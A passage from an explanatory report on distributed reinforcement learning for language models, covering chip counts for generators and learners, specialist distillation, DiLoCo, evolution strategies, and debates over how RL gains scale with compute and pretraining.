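|---|---|---|
| k, rollouts generated per rollout used | 1 | Assumption |
| B, rollouts per update | 8,192 | Largest efficient batch in Tencent's experiment |
| L, tokens per rollout | 20,000 | Assumption |
| N, active parameters | 30 billion | Assumption, close to Composer 2's 32 billion |
| u, utilisation | 5% | Assumption, slightly below the 7% in the earlier example |
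| F, peak operations per second | 10¹⁵ | Approximate speed of an Nvidia H100 |
| t, seconds per update | 100 | Assumption |

The generators have to write 164 million tokens per update, which takes 9.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations in 100 seconds, so the learner can use about 2,000 generating chips.

The batch size comes from a model with 3 billion active parameters and rollouts limited to about 16,000 tokens, so applying it to this larger model is an assumption. The number of chips needed is also proportional to every quantity in the numerator, so 500 chips would be enough if the average rollout had 5,000 tokens instead of 20,000.

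The next table varies k and N and leaves the other values unchanged. With groups of eight, a k of 3 corresponds to a pass rate of 5 percent and a k of 13 to 1 percent. The last column gives the size of the learner, assuming 6N operations per token and 40 percent utilisation.

| Active parameters | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 13 | Learning chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 200 | 590 | 2,600 | 74 |
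| 30 billion | 2,000 | 5,900 | 26,000 | 740 |
| 100 billion | 6,600 | 20,000 | 85,000 | 2,500 |

Hard tasks and large models can therefore use tens of thousands of chips to generate rollouts. Increasing k requires more chips for generation but not for the learner, while increasing N requires more for both.

A larger batch can use more generating chips only if the learner grows too. With a fixed learner, a batch four times as large takes about four times as long to process, so B and t rise together and the number of generating chips stays the same. If the learner is also four times as large, an update still takes 100 seconds, and a batch of 32,768 rollouts would need about 7,900 generating chips and 2,900 learning chips. By Tencent's figures, though, the run would use 60 percent more rollouts than with batches of 8,192.

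Faster updates also let the learner use more generators, but they make the rollouts staler. In the earlier example of a generator with eight H100s, each rollout grew by about 45 tokens per second, so a 20,000-token rollout takes a little over seven minutes. If updates are 100 seconds apart, the learner updates the policy more than four times in that period. If they were 10 seconds apart, the learner could use 20,000 generating chips, but it would update the policy about 44 times during each rollout. The learner itself would need about 7,400 chips, which would have to combine their gradients every 10 seconds.

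## Can the updates themselves be divided among several learners?

Yes, and AI companies already divide them by subject. They train separate specialists in mathematics, programming and other skills, each with its own learner, then train one model to imitate them all. Learners can also train copies of one model and occasionally average their weights, but in reinforcement learning this has worked only in tests on small models. A third method, evolution strategies, replaces gradients with random trials and needs almost no communication, but the number of trials may grow with the size of the model. With all three methods, each update must still build on the one before.

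### One learner for each subject

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the method that Xiaomi uses. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers from every subject. They then make a copy for each subject and train it with reinforcement learning. The copies exchange nothing during this stage, so the learners can be thousands of kilometres apart. Finally, the developers combine the specialists through multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

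1. The student, another copy of the fine-tuned model, writes a rollout.
2. The system sends the rollout to the specialist in that subject, which acts as the teacher.
3. The teacher reads the text and calculates the probability it would have given each token.
4. The learner makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

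The advantage of each token is

log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2, the advantage is +1.1 when the teacher gave it 0.6 and −1.4 when the teacher gave it 0.05. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a teacher provides much more information per rollout.

In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the student reached its teachers' level after about 25,000 rollouts in instruction following and 30,000 in programming. A model trained on all subjects together needed 150,000 to 180,000 rollouts in each to come close. This comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it was, because it leaves out the 150,000 to 175,000 rollouts already used to train each teacher.

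Teachers can also be far from the student, since they receive text and return one number per token. Ma and colleagues ran each teacher as a separate service. This added almost no time, because the teachers processed finished rollouts while the student was generating others.

### What combining gains and loses

Ma and colleagues compared six ways of giving one model skills in mathematics, instruction following and programming. In the table, 0 percent is the model's performance before reinforcement learning, and 100 percent is each specialist's performance in its own subject.

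| Method | Share of the specialists' gains |
|---|---|
| Specialists, then distillation | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 88% |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' saved rollouts | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

The distilled model's lead over the model trained on all subjects together is less certain than it looks. More than half of it comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the distilled model solved 50.4 percent of the problems and the jointly trained model solved 48.8 percent, a difference of 8 problems out of 500 with one attempt at each. Still, distillation only has to do about as well as joint training to be useful to a pool, because it lets the specialists train in separate places.

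Training on one subject after another did worse because training on later subjects weakened what the model had learned from earlier ones. Mathematics was the second subject, and the model's score on it fell during training on programming.

Merging the weights directly requires no further training:

combined weights = starting weights + λ × (sum of the specialists' changes)

Averaging three specialists sets λ to one third, which shrinks each specialist's changes by two thirds. That fits the 33 percent in the table. A better choice of λ recovered most of the gains, but Ma and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on λ and the test. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also describes merging as less reliable for large language models and uses it only to give the student a better starting point for distillation.

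The teachers and the student have to come from the same model. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen model, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 percent before distillation to 51.6 percent. With the original specialist, it rose to 65.3 percent. The larger model gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so the student learned mostly what to avoid. Members of a pool therefore can't each train whatever model they like and combine the results this way.

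Distillation can also lose skills. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
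| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched or nearly matched its teachers in mathematics and programming but closed only a third of the gap with its teacher in web search. The search teacher was the only one in the comparison that Xiaomi had trained on example answers instead of with reinforcement learning, which may have made it less like the student. In creative writing, no teacher was better than the student, and the student got worse.

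*Branch and Consolidate* reports that NVIDIA protects such skills in its Nemotron 3 Ultra model by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher wherever there is no specialist. Xiaomi's report lists the student as its own best teacher for creative writing, so this may not always be enough.

### Specialists in the largest models

Distillation from specialists is now common. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters for which the company replaced reinforcement learning on mixed subjects with distillation from more than ten specialists. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each. *Motif 3* (2026) reports seven specialists, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports five.

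According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu instead trained its 744-billion-parameter model first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and then on general skills. The company used distillation between stages to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned, but each stage still had to finish before the next could start.

Developers disagree about how much information a teacher should send. DeepSeek found that comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for only the token the student chose made the gradient noisy and often made training unstable. It therefore compares their probabilities for all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Because these would fill gigabytes per rollout, DeepSeek stores only the teacher's last internal state for each token in the rollout and recalculates the probabilities from it during training. In the largest model this state has 7,168 numbers, so a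 10,000-token rollout takes up about 143 megabytes at two bytes per number.

Ma and colleagues got slightly better results from one number per token than from the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that the full set of probabilities may matter more when there are many teachers. If so, the specialists could train far apart, but distillation would work best in one data centre. Even with the compact method, the teachers would have to send more than a terabyte of data for 8,192 rollouts.

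Separate learners probably duplicate some work. Xiaomi found that reinforcement learning on programming tasks also improved MiMo-V2-Flash at mathematics and general reasoning, so learners trained on different subjects may each learn some of the same things.

### Averaging only occasionally

Several learners can also train one model on the same subject without exchanging gradients at every update. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which dates from 2023 and was designed for pretraining. One round works as follows:

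1. All the learners start with the same weights.
2. Each learner makes H updates on its own data, without contacting the others.
3. Each learner subtracts its final weights from its starting weights.
4. The learners average these differences, and a second optimizer uses the average to change the shared weights.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.5000, and four learners move it to 0.4990, 0.4992, 0.4994 and 0.5000, an average decrease of 0.0006. Under the standard settings that Miahi and Belilovsky give, the second optimizer would lower the weight by 0.0008 in the first round, to 0.4992. In later rounds, it also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

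Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years if the learners exchanged gradients at every update. If they communicated only once every 500 updates, the exchanges would take 10 years. Sending 4-bit instead of 32-bit numbers would cut this to 15 months.

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to pretrain INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet. The learners made 100 updates per round, which took about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges part of the model at a time while training continues, so the learners wait less. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the number of updates from round to round.

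The model learns less from the same amount of computing as the number of learners grows. From a 2025 scaling study, Epoch AI concludes that going from one learner to eight costs as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, it is roughly the number of learners to the power of 0.195:

| Learners | Penalty | Equivalent number without the penalty |
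|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 1,700 |

Only the first row rests on measurements, and Epoch AI calls its own extrapolation to 10,000 learners naive.

In ordinary DiLoCo, one slow or broken learner delays all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets each learner work at its own pace and has a central machine combine the results. The resulting models did about as well on tests as models from ordinary data-parallel training, and training continued even when the researchers deliberately caused hardware failures. Pretraining a model this way also did not make it worse at learning from later training. But the researchers did not divide the reinforcement learning itself among the learners.

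Miahi and Belilovsky used DiLoCo to divide the updates among four learners, in what they believe is the first such test on language models. They trained three Qwen models and a Llama model, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. In most cases, DiLoCo's results were close to those of learners that exchanged gradients at every update.

The learners could make only 4 updates per round with the Llama model and 8 with the Qwen models, far fewer than the 500 possible in pretraining. The generators received new shared weights only at the end of each round, so rollouts became staler with every update a learner made. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a modified GRPO that makes 1,024 updates with each collection of rollouts, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Longer rounds might therefore be possible, but with several learners, their weights would also drift apart.

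With so few updates per round, the size of each exchange matters more. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each learner's differences took up 30.5 gigabytes, which would take four minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. Miahi and Belilovsky reduced this to 1.77 gigabytes, or 14 seconds, by sending only the differences large enough to change a weight's 16-bit value. Each learner saves the smaller differences and adds them to those of the next round. The method slowed some runs at first, but the final models did as well as those trained with ordinary DiLoCo.

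### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies need no learner at all. Many workers each try a random change to the model, and the update favours the changes that scored well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Each worker i starts with the same weights, θ, and adds a small random number to every one. The full set of random numbers is εᵢ.
2. The worker tests the altered model on some tasks and reports one score. This takes only forward passes.
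3. The system subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives zᵢ.
4. With N workers and a learning rate of α, the new weights are θ + α × (z₁ε₁ + … + z_Nε_N) ÷ N.

If four workers score 40, 50, 50 and 60 percent, their z values are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update moves the model towards the fourth worker's change and away from the first worker's.

Each change has as many numbers as the model has weights, but workers don't have to send them because any machine can regenerate them from a seed, the starting value for a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same numbers. Each worker can send just its seed and its score, about 16 bytes in total, and every machine can recreate all the changes and calculate the new weights. With 1,000 workers, each machine downloads 16 kilobytes per update, compared with 640 megabytes for a weight delta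 of a 32-billion-parameter model.

The disadvantage is that one score says very little about billions of weights. It measures only whether the model improves in one random direction. If the scores are exact and the changes small, the alignment between the update and the true gradient is about

√(N ÷ (N + d))

where d is the number of weights. An alignment of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With 1,000 trials and a billion weights, the alignment is 0.001. Doubling it takes four times as many trials, and reaching 0.7 takes about a billion.

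In practice, the method works better than this suggests. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. A likely reason is that only a few directions matter much for a given task in a pretrained model, so random movement in the others does little harm.

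Noisy scores also increase the number of rollouts needed. If a worker tests its model with 200 rollouts and half of them succeed, the score has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which could hide the effect of a small change to the model. A thousand such workers would generate 200,000 rollouts for one update, 24 times as many as the largest efficient batch in Tencent's experiment with GRPO.

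Evolution strategies may be most useful when a score is hard to turn into a gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses them to train models to recognise whether they know an answer. The score depends on how the model's answer relates to its separate statement about whether it knows the answer.

### What still has to happen in order

| | What can happen separately | What still happens in order | Largest model |
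|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Reinforcement learning in each subject | Updates within a subject, then distillation | 1.6 trillion parameters |
| DiLoCo in reinforcement learning | 4 to 8 updates at a time | Updates within a round, and the rounds themselves | 7 billion parameters |
| Evolution strategies | All the trials for one update | The updates | Billions of parameters |

Training specialists separately does not always reduce the number of successive updates. Based on the batch sizes that Ma and colleagues report, their longest specialist run took about 230 updates and distillation took about 50 more, for a total of about 280. Training on all subjects together took about 250 updates because the batches were larger, while training on one subject after another took about 540.

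The advantage over joint training is that a pool's learners can be in different places, and each can use a full batch of rollouts. By the earlier estimate, a learner for a model with 30 billion active parameters can keep about 2,000 generating chips busy, so ten specialists could use about 20,000.

Ma and colleagues repeated the process by training new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the combined model, then distilling them back into it. The second round raised the combined model's share of the original specialists' gains from 94 to 99 percent, but it could not start until the first had finished.

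## Does more reinforcement learning keep raising capability?

More reinforcement learning keeps raising capability, but the gains shrink as a run goes on. In the largest experiment with a published curve, the score levelled off near a ceiling the researchers had predicted halfway through the run. Larger batches, longer rollouts or a better pretrained model can raise the ceiling. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from longer reasoning, and about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new solutions or makes it use familiar ones more often.

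### The share of training computing

Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours on it for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put this at 3.75 percent of the computing used for pretraining. If the figure compares chip-hours, the share of arithmetic would have been smaller, because generation uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. At the utilisation rates in the earlier example, that share would be under 2 percent. In June 2025, Patel and AJ still described the companies' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, especially next to pretraining.

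Reinforcement learning's share of training compute then rose quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, reads a chart from the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 as showing that xAI used equal amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

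Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, took more computing than pretraining had. That comparison also depends on how much computing the pretraining took, since a smaller amount is easier to exceed.

The share is unknown for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ord guessed in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had not quite caught up with pretraining at these companies. OpenAI's graph of o1's progress during training has no numbers on the computing axis. Meta plots Muse Spark's progress against training steps, which don't show how much computing was used either. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that it greatly increased the training computing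 spent on coding tasks for a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, but the quoted statement gives no amount.

### A predictable ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to find out how scores rise with computing. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it every 100 updates on 1,000 problems they had kept aside. In their standard runs, 64 chips generated rollouts and 16 learned from them. The curve they fitted is

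R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C chip-hours of training. R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the number of chip-hours needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The score climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of its longest run, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 because the curve does not cover the start of training. It then used the curve to predict the next 50,000 chip-hours, and the results matched closely. The predicted ceiling was 64.5 percent. A power law, which researchers normally fit to pretraining, wrongly implied that the model would eventually solve every problem.

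Several changes raised the ceiling:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Length limit raised from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| 2,048 rollouts per update instead of 768 | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 61.0% | 71.0% |

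Repeated runs differed by up to about 2 points, so the middle two gains are modest but probably real. The first row comes from an early version of the training method. Using more precise numbers reduces the mismatch between the probabilities that the generators and the learner calculate. This made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the team had improved the rest of the method, but it still helped Scout.

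Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. These included how the learner averaged rollouts of different lengths and how it scaled their advantages. When the team undid one choice at a time in its finished method, ScaleRL, the ceiling stayed about the same but most runs learned less efficiently. Changing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, with the same total batch, also made little difference.

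ScaleRL let the learner run up to eight updates ahead of the generators. Its predictable gains therefore came from training on slightly stale rollouts, which a well-run pool would also provide.

Less stable methods failed before reaching a ceiling. Ordinary GRPO, set up as DeepSeek had used it, became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues link such failures to rollouts that hit the length limit before finishing. With 768 rollouts per update, training usually became unstable once 10 to 15 percent were cut off.

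### What a tenfold increase buys

How much a run gains from ten times as much computing depends on where it is on its curve. The next table uses the values that Khatri and colleagues fitted for two batch sizes. With 768 rollouts per update, Cmid is 2,542 chip-hours and B is 1.92. With 2,048 rollouts, Cmid is 10,909 chip-hours and B is 1.70. Both runs are assumed to start from a score of 30 percent.

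| Chip-hours | 768 rollouts per update | 2,048 rollouts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58.9% | 46.0% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |
| 1 million | 61.0% | 64.5% |

With the larger batch, going from 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours adds almost 18 points, and the next tenfold increase adds less than 1. The smaller batch is far ahead at 10,000 chip-hours but has almost reached its ceiling. The larger batch overtakes it at around 38,000 chip-hours, so a developer who compared them in a short test would choose the wrong one for a long run.

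The bottom row extends the curves ten times beyond the longest run. The smaller-batch figure for 100,000 chip-hours is also an extrapolation, because the team followed that run only to 16,000.

Batch size also affects how many generators a pool can use. Khatri and colleagues increased the computing within each run by making more updates, up to 7,400 in the longest, and extra generators do little to shorten a long series of updates. Larger batches can use more generators, and in this experiment they also led to a higher final score. The smaller-batch runs stopped improving early on tests outside the training problems, even while their scores on the 1,000 reserved problems kept rising.

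### A ceiling or a straight line?

Studies published in 2026 confirm that scores rise predictably over a limited range, but they disagree about what happens beyond it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that each tenfold increase in the number of training steps added about the same number of points on the training problems (log-linear growth). Accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly. Meta's graphs show no ceiling, but this growth can't continue indefinitely because scores can't exceed 100 percent.

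Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both curves to the results, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power used. Over the first 200 steps, the curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

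The team also showed mathematically that both curves can closely approximate the same learning process over a short range. A good fit to a short run is therefore weak evidence about a much longer one. Predictions worked best for mathematics, the main subject of the training, and were less reliable for programming and planning tests, where scores rose and fell during training. Khatri and colleagues had made their most precise predictions on problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is an easier test.

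Whether capability appears to level off can also depend on how it is measured. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). The average game score was hard to extrapolate. The team then compared pairs of agents by which one scored higher on each level, and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing, and small runs could be used to predict the ratings of runs up to a hundred times larger.

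A tenfold increase added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. By the usual Elo formula, the better-trained agent would outscore its predecessor on about 80 percent of levels. An agent can keep gaining Elo points as long as it keeps beating earlier agents, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Mathematics scores may therefore level off partly because the test has too few problems left that the model can still learn to solve.

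According to Zheng and colleagues' formulas, the best use of ten times as much computing is to make the network about 2.7 times as large and have it play 3.7 times as much. The best batch size becomes 1.8 to 2.5 times as large, so the number of successive updates only has to rise by a factor of 1.5 to 2. If language models behaved similarly, a pool could use most of a tenfold increase in computing without running ten times as long. But these were tiny networks learning games, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that such laws hold for every environment. In Craftax, the best network size did not grow steadily with the computing budget.

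### Ord's case for poor returns

Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models little for the computing it uses, and that it helps mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. He starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, each showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, over roughly a hundredfold increase in computing. The first graph varies the computing used for reinforcement learning, and the second varies how much the trained model uses to reason before answering.

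Thinking for longer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The line for reinforcement learning is therefore about half as steep, so reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to go from 20 to 80 percent. OpenAI's graph for o3 supports this estimate, because a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning took the score from about 26 to 88 percent.

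A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning should then improve performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. Ord finds the same relationship between successive OpenAI models. o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 needed about three times as many to match GPT-5. He assumes that each newer model had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before it, which is uncertain for GPT-5.

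Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) notes that pretraining computing grew by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4, or about a hundredfold per generation. Earlier estimates suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining takes about a thousandfold increase in the computing used for thinking. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does for the same gain, matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning computing.

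The early increases were cheap because reinforcement learning started from such a small base. Later ones are not:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Increase in total training computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |

Longer reasoning also adds to the cost of every answer, whereas developers pay for training only once. Ord attributes some of the gain from the first move from an ordinary model to a reasoning model to better answers at the same length, but more of it to reasoning that was about 30 times as long.

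The estimate for mathematics is plausible over the range that OpenAI showed. In the ScaleRL example, the run with the larger batch gained about 18 points from a tenfold increase in compute in the middle of its curve. This is close to the 16 points implied by Ord's figures, though the match depends partly on the assumed starting score. The comparison with a GPT generation is much weaker, because it combines several rough conversion rates and extends them far beyond the measurements.

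### Replies to Ord

Ord explains the shallow slope by pointing out that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation from reinforcement learning as from pretraining. One objection is that a constant disadvantage would only shift the curve to the right. If one method always needs 10,000 times as much computing for the same result, both methods still gain the same number of points from each further tenfold increase in computing. The slope would be shallower only if the disadvantage grew during training, which could happen if the remaining tasks have lower success rates, so that more rollouts fail for each one that succeeds.

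Critics also argue that public comparisons between models can't separate the causes of improvement. A new model may have different pretraining, post-training problems and test settings, as well as more reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, pretraining doesn't explain the differences among them, but changes in training tasks and methods still could. A clean test would compare versions of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and the same limit on reasoning length.

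ScaleRL comes close to such a test. Khatri and colleagues capped each rollout at about 14,000 tokens, and scores still rose throughout training. Raising the cap to 32,000 lifted the ceiling on scores by only 3.5 points. The team had trained the model on examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning, so it didn't have to learn to reason at length from scratch. Rollouts may still have grown longer within the cap, but the experiment suggests that reinforcement learning does more than increase the number of tokens a model can use.

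Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning shorter. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking during training. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. Its solutions then grew longer again, and its scores rose further. A model that uses long reasoning at one point in training may therefore use less later.

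Developers can also get further use from long reasoning by saving correct long solutions as synthetic data. A model trained on them may then solve similar problems with less reasoning, so some of the gain from longer thinking would not require the extra computation with each use. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the gain remains. The method depends on graders, which can check only some kinds of answer.

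Critics suggest that reinforcement learning raises the highest score a model can reach by thinking longer. A model that has only been pretrained might never match a reasoning model, even with a hundred times as many tokens. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning productive, and considers this its main benefit. He and his critics still disagree, mainly about what customers will pay for. Ord doubts that most will pay for ever longer reasoning, while his critics expect them to pay much more for models that can complete longer and more valuable tasks.

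### New solutions or likelier ones?

A model that solves more problems on its first attempt may have learned new methods, or it may just use its best existing methods more often. To distinguish the two, researchers give it many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

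1 − (1 − p)^k

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time, as in this example with two problems:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 1% | 20.5% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved models' results when they had few attempts at a problem, but that the original models solved more problems when they had many. This suggested that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. *ProRL* reported the opposite in the same year for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained much longer than usual.

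Cheng and colleagues found that the same training method can raise or lower pass@1,024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change in pass@1,024 on CodeContests, a programming test.

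Meta's results for Muse Spark also suggest that reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve, since pass@1 and pass@16 rose together. This evidence is limited because Meta measured both on the training problems and with only 16 attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has only a 15 percent chance of solving it in 16 attempts, so losing that ability would barely lower pass@16.

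A program can also reach a correct answer by chance if it gets enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess at random, but some of their correct answers may come from faulty reasoning. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which checking the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison between trained and untrained models.

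They also used a language model to sort the answers to 240 questions by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra. The Qwen model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards, in equal-sized samples of up to 16 attempts. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, the original model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used binary search, a faster method, in 11 of its 16 attempts.

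This doesn't prove that training created those strategies. If the original model used a strategy in 5 percent of its attempts, there is a 44 percent chance that it would not appear in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues prove that making rare strategies more common is enough to widen a model's range. Their proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it doesn't show whether real models also learn new ones.

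The distinction matters less in practice when a solution was extremely rare before training. A model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate to 1 in 10, the model can do something its users could not previously rely on, even if the solution was always possible.

Losing rare solutions can also hold back later training, because a model that no longer produces them may learn nothing from problems that require them, no matter how many generators a pool provides.

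### How far pretraining sets the limit

The pretrained model determines which successes reinforcement learning can find with a reasonable amount of computing. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and each rollout takes 10,000 tokens, it has to write about 10 billion tokens for each success. The machine with eight H100s from the earlier example would need almost 13 days to generate them. If pretraining raised the success rate to 1 in 1,000, the same machine would need about 18 minutes per success.

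Better pretrained models also learn more from the same reinforcement learning. In the ScaleRL experiments, Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the computing for reinforcement learning, and its performance ceiling was 10 points higher. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that reducing the prediction error of Cursor's model during continued pretraining improved its performance after reinforcement learning.

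In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers used chess to study both stages from the beginning, pretraining models on records of human play and then improving them with reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining consistently improved pass@k when the number of attempts was large. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies the range of solutions that reinforcement learning draws on. However, human chess moves are much narrower training data than the text used for a general model.

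As computing budgets grow, the best share for reinforcement learning may eventually fall, so its recent growth need not continue. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to calculate the best split between pretraining, learning from worked examples and reinforcement learning. Pretraining gets the largest share. The share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls. With a fixed budget, it also rises when the intermediate steps in the worked examples contain more errors, because reinforcement learning doesn't have to copy those steps. The model is too simple to be used to set percentages for real projects.

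Cursor's plans also go beyond more reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes another round of training, with harder tasks and new learning methods, on the same Kimi K2.5 model that Composer 2 started from. It also announces a significantly larger model that Cursor is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. That total includes pretraining, so it doesn't show how much more reinforcement learning Cursor plans to do.

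The pretrained model also affects which skills outside the training subject get better or worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a training recipe that worked on one model will have the same side effects on another.

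Developers can train a model to solve harder problems without repeating its pretraining. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a method in which developers first collect worked solutions to problems the model can't solve. The model learns from these solutions until it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to be useful, and the developers then increase the number of rollouts until it solves the problem reliably. If the model still can't solve a problem, they collect more solutions instead of using more computing power on failed attempts. At the end, they retrain the original model on the accumulated material so that it doesn't forget what it learned in earlier rounds.

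## How much computing does synthetic data absorb, and what does it improve?

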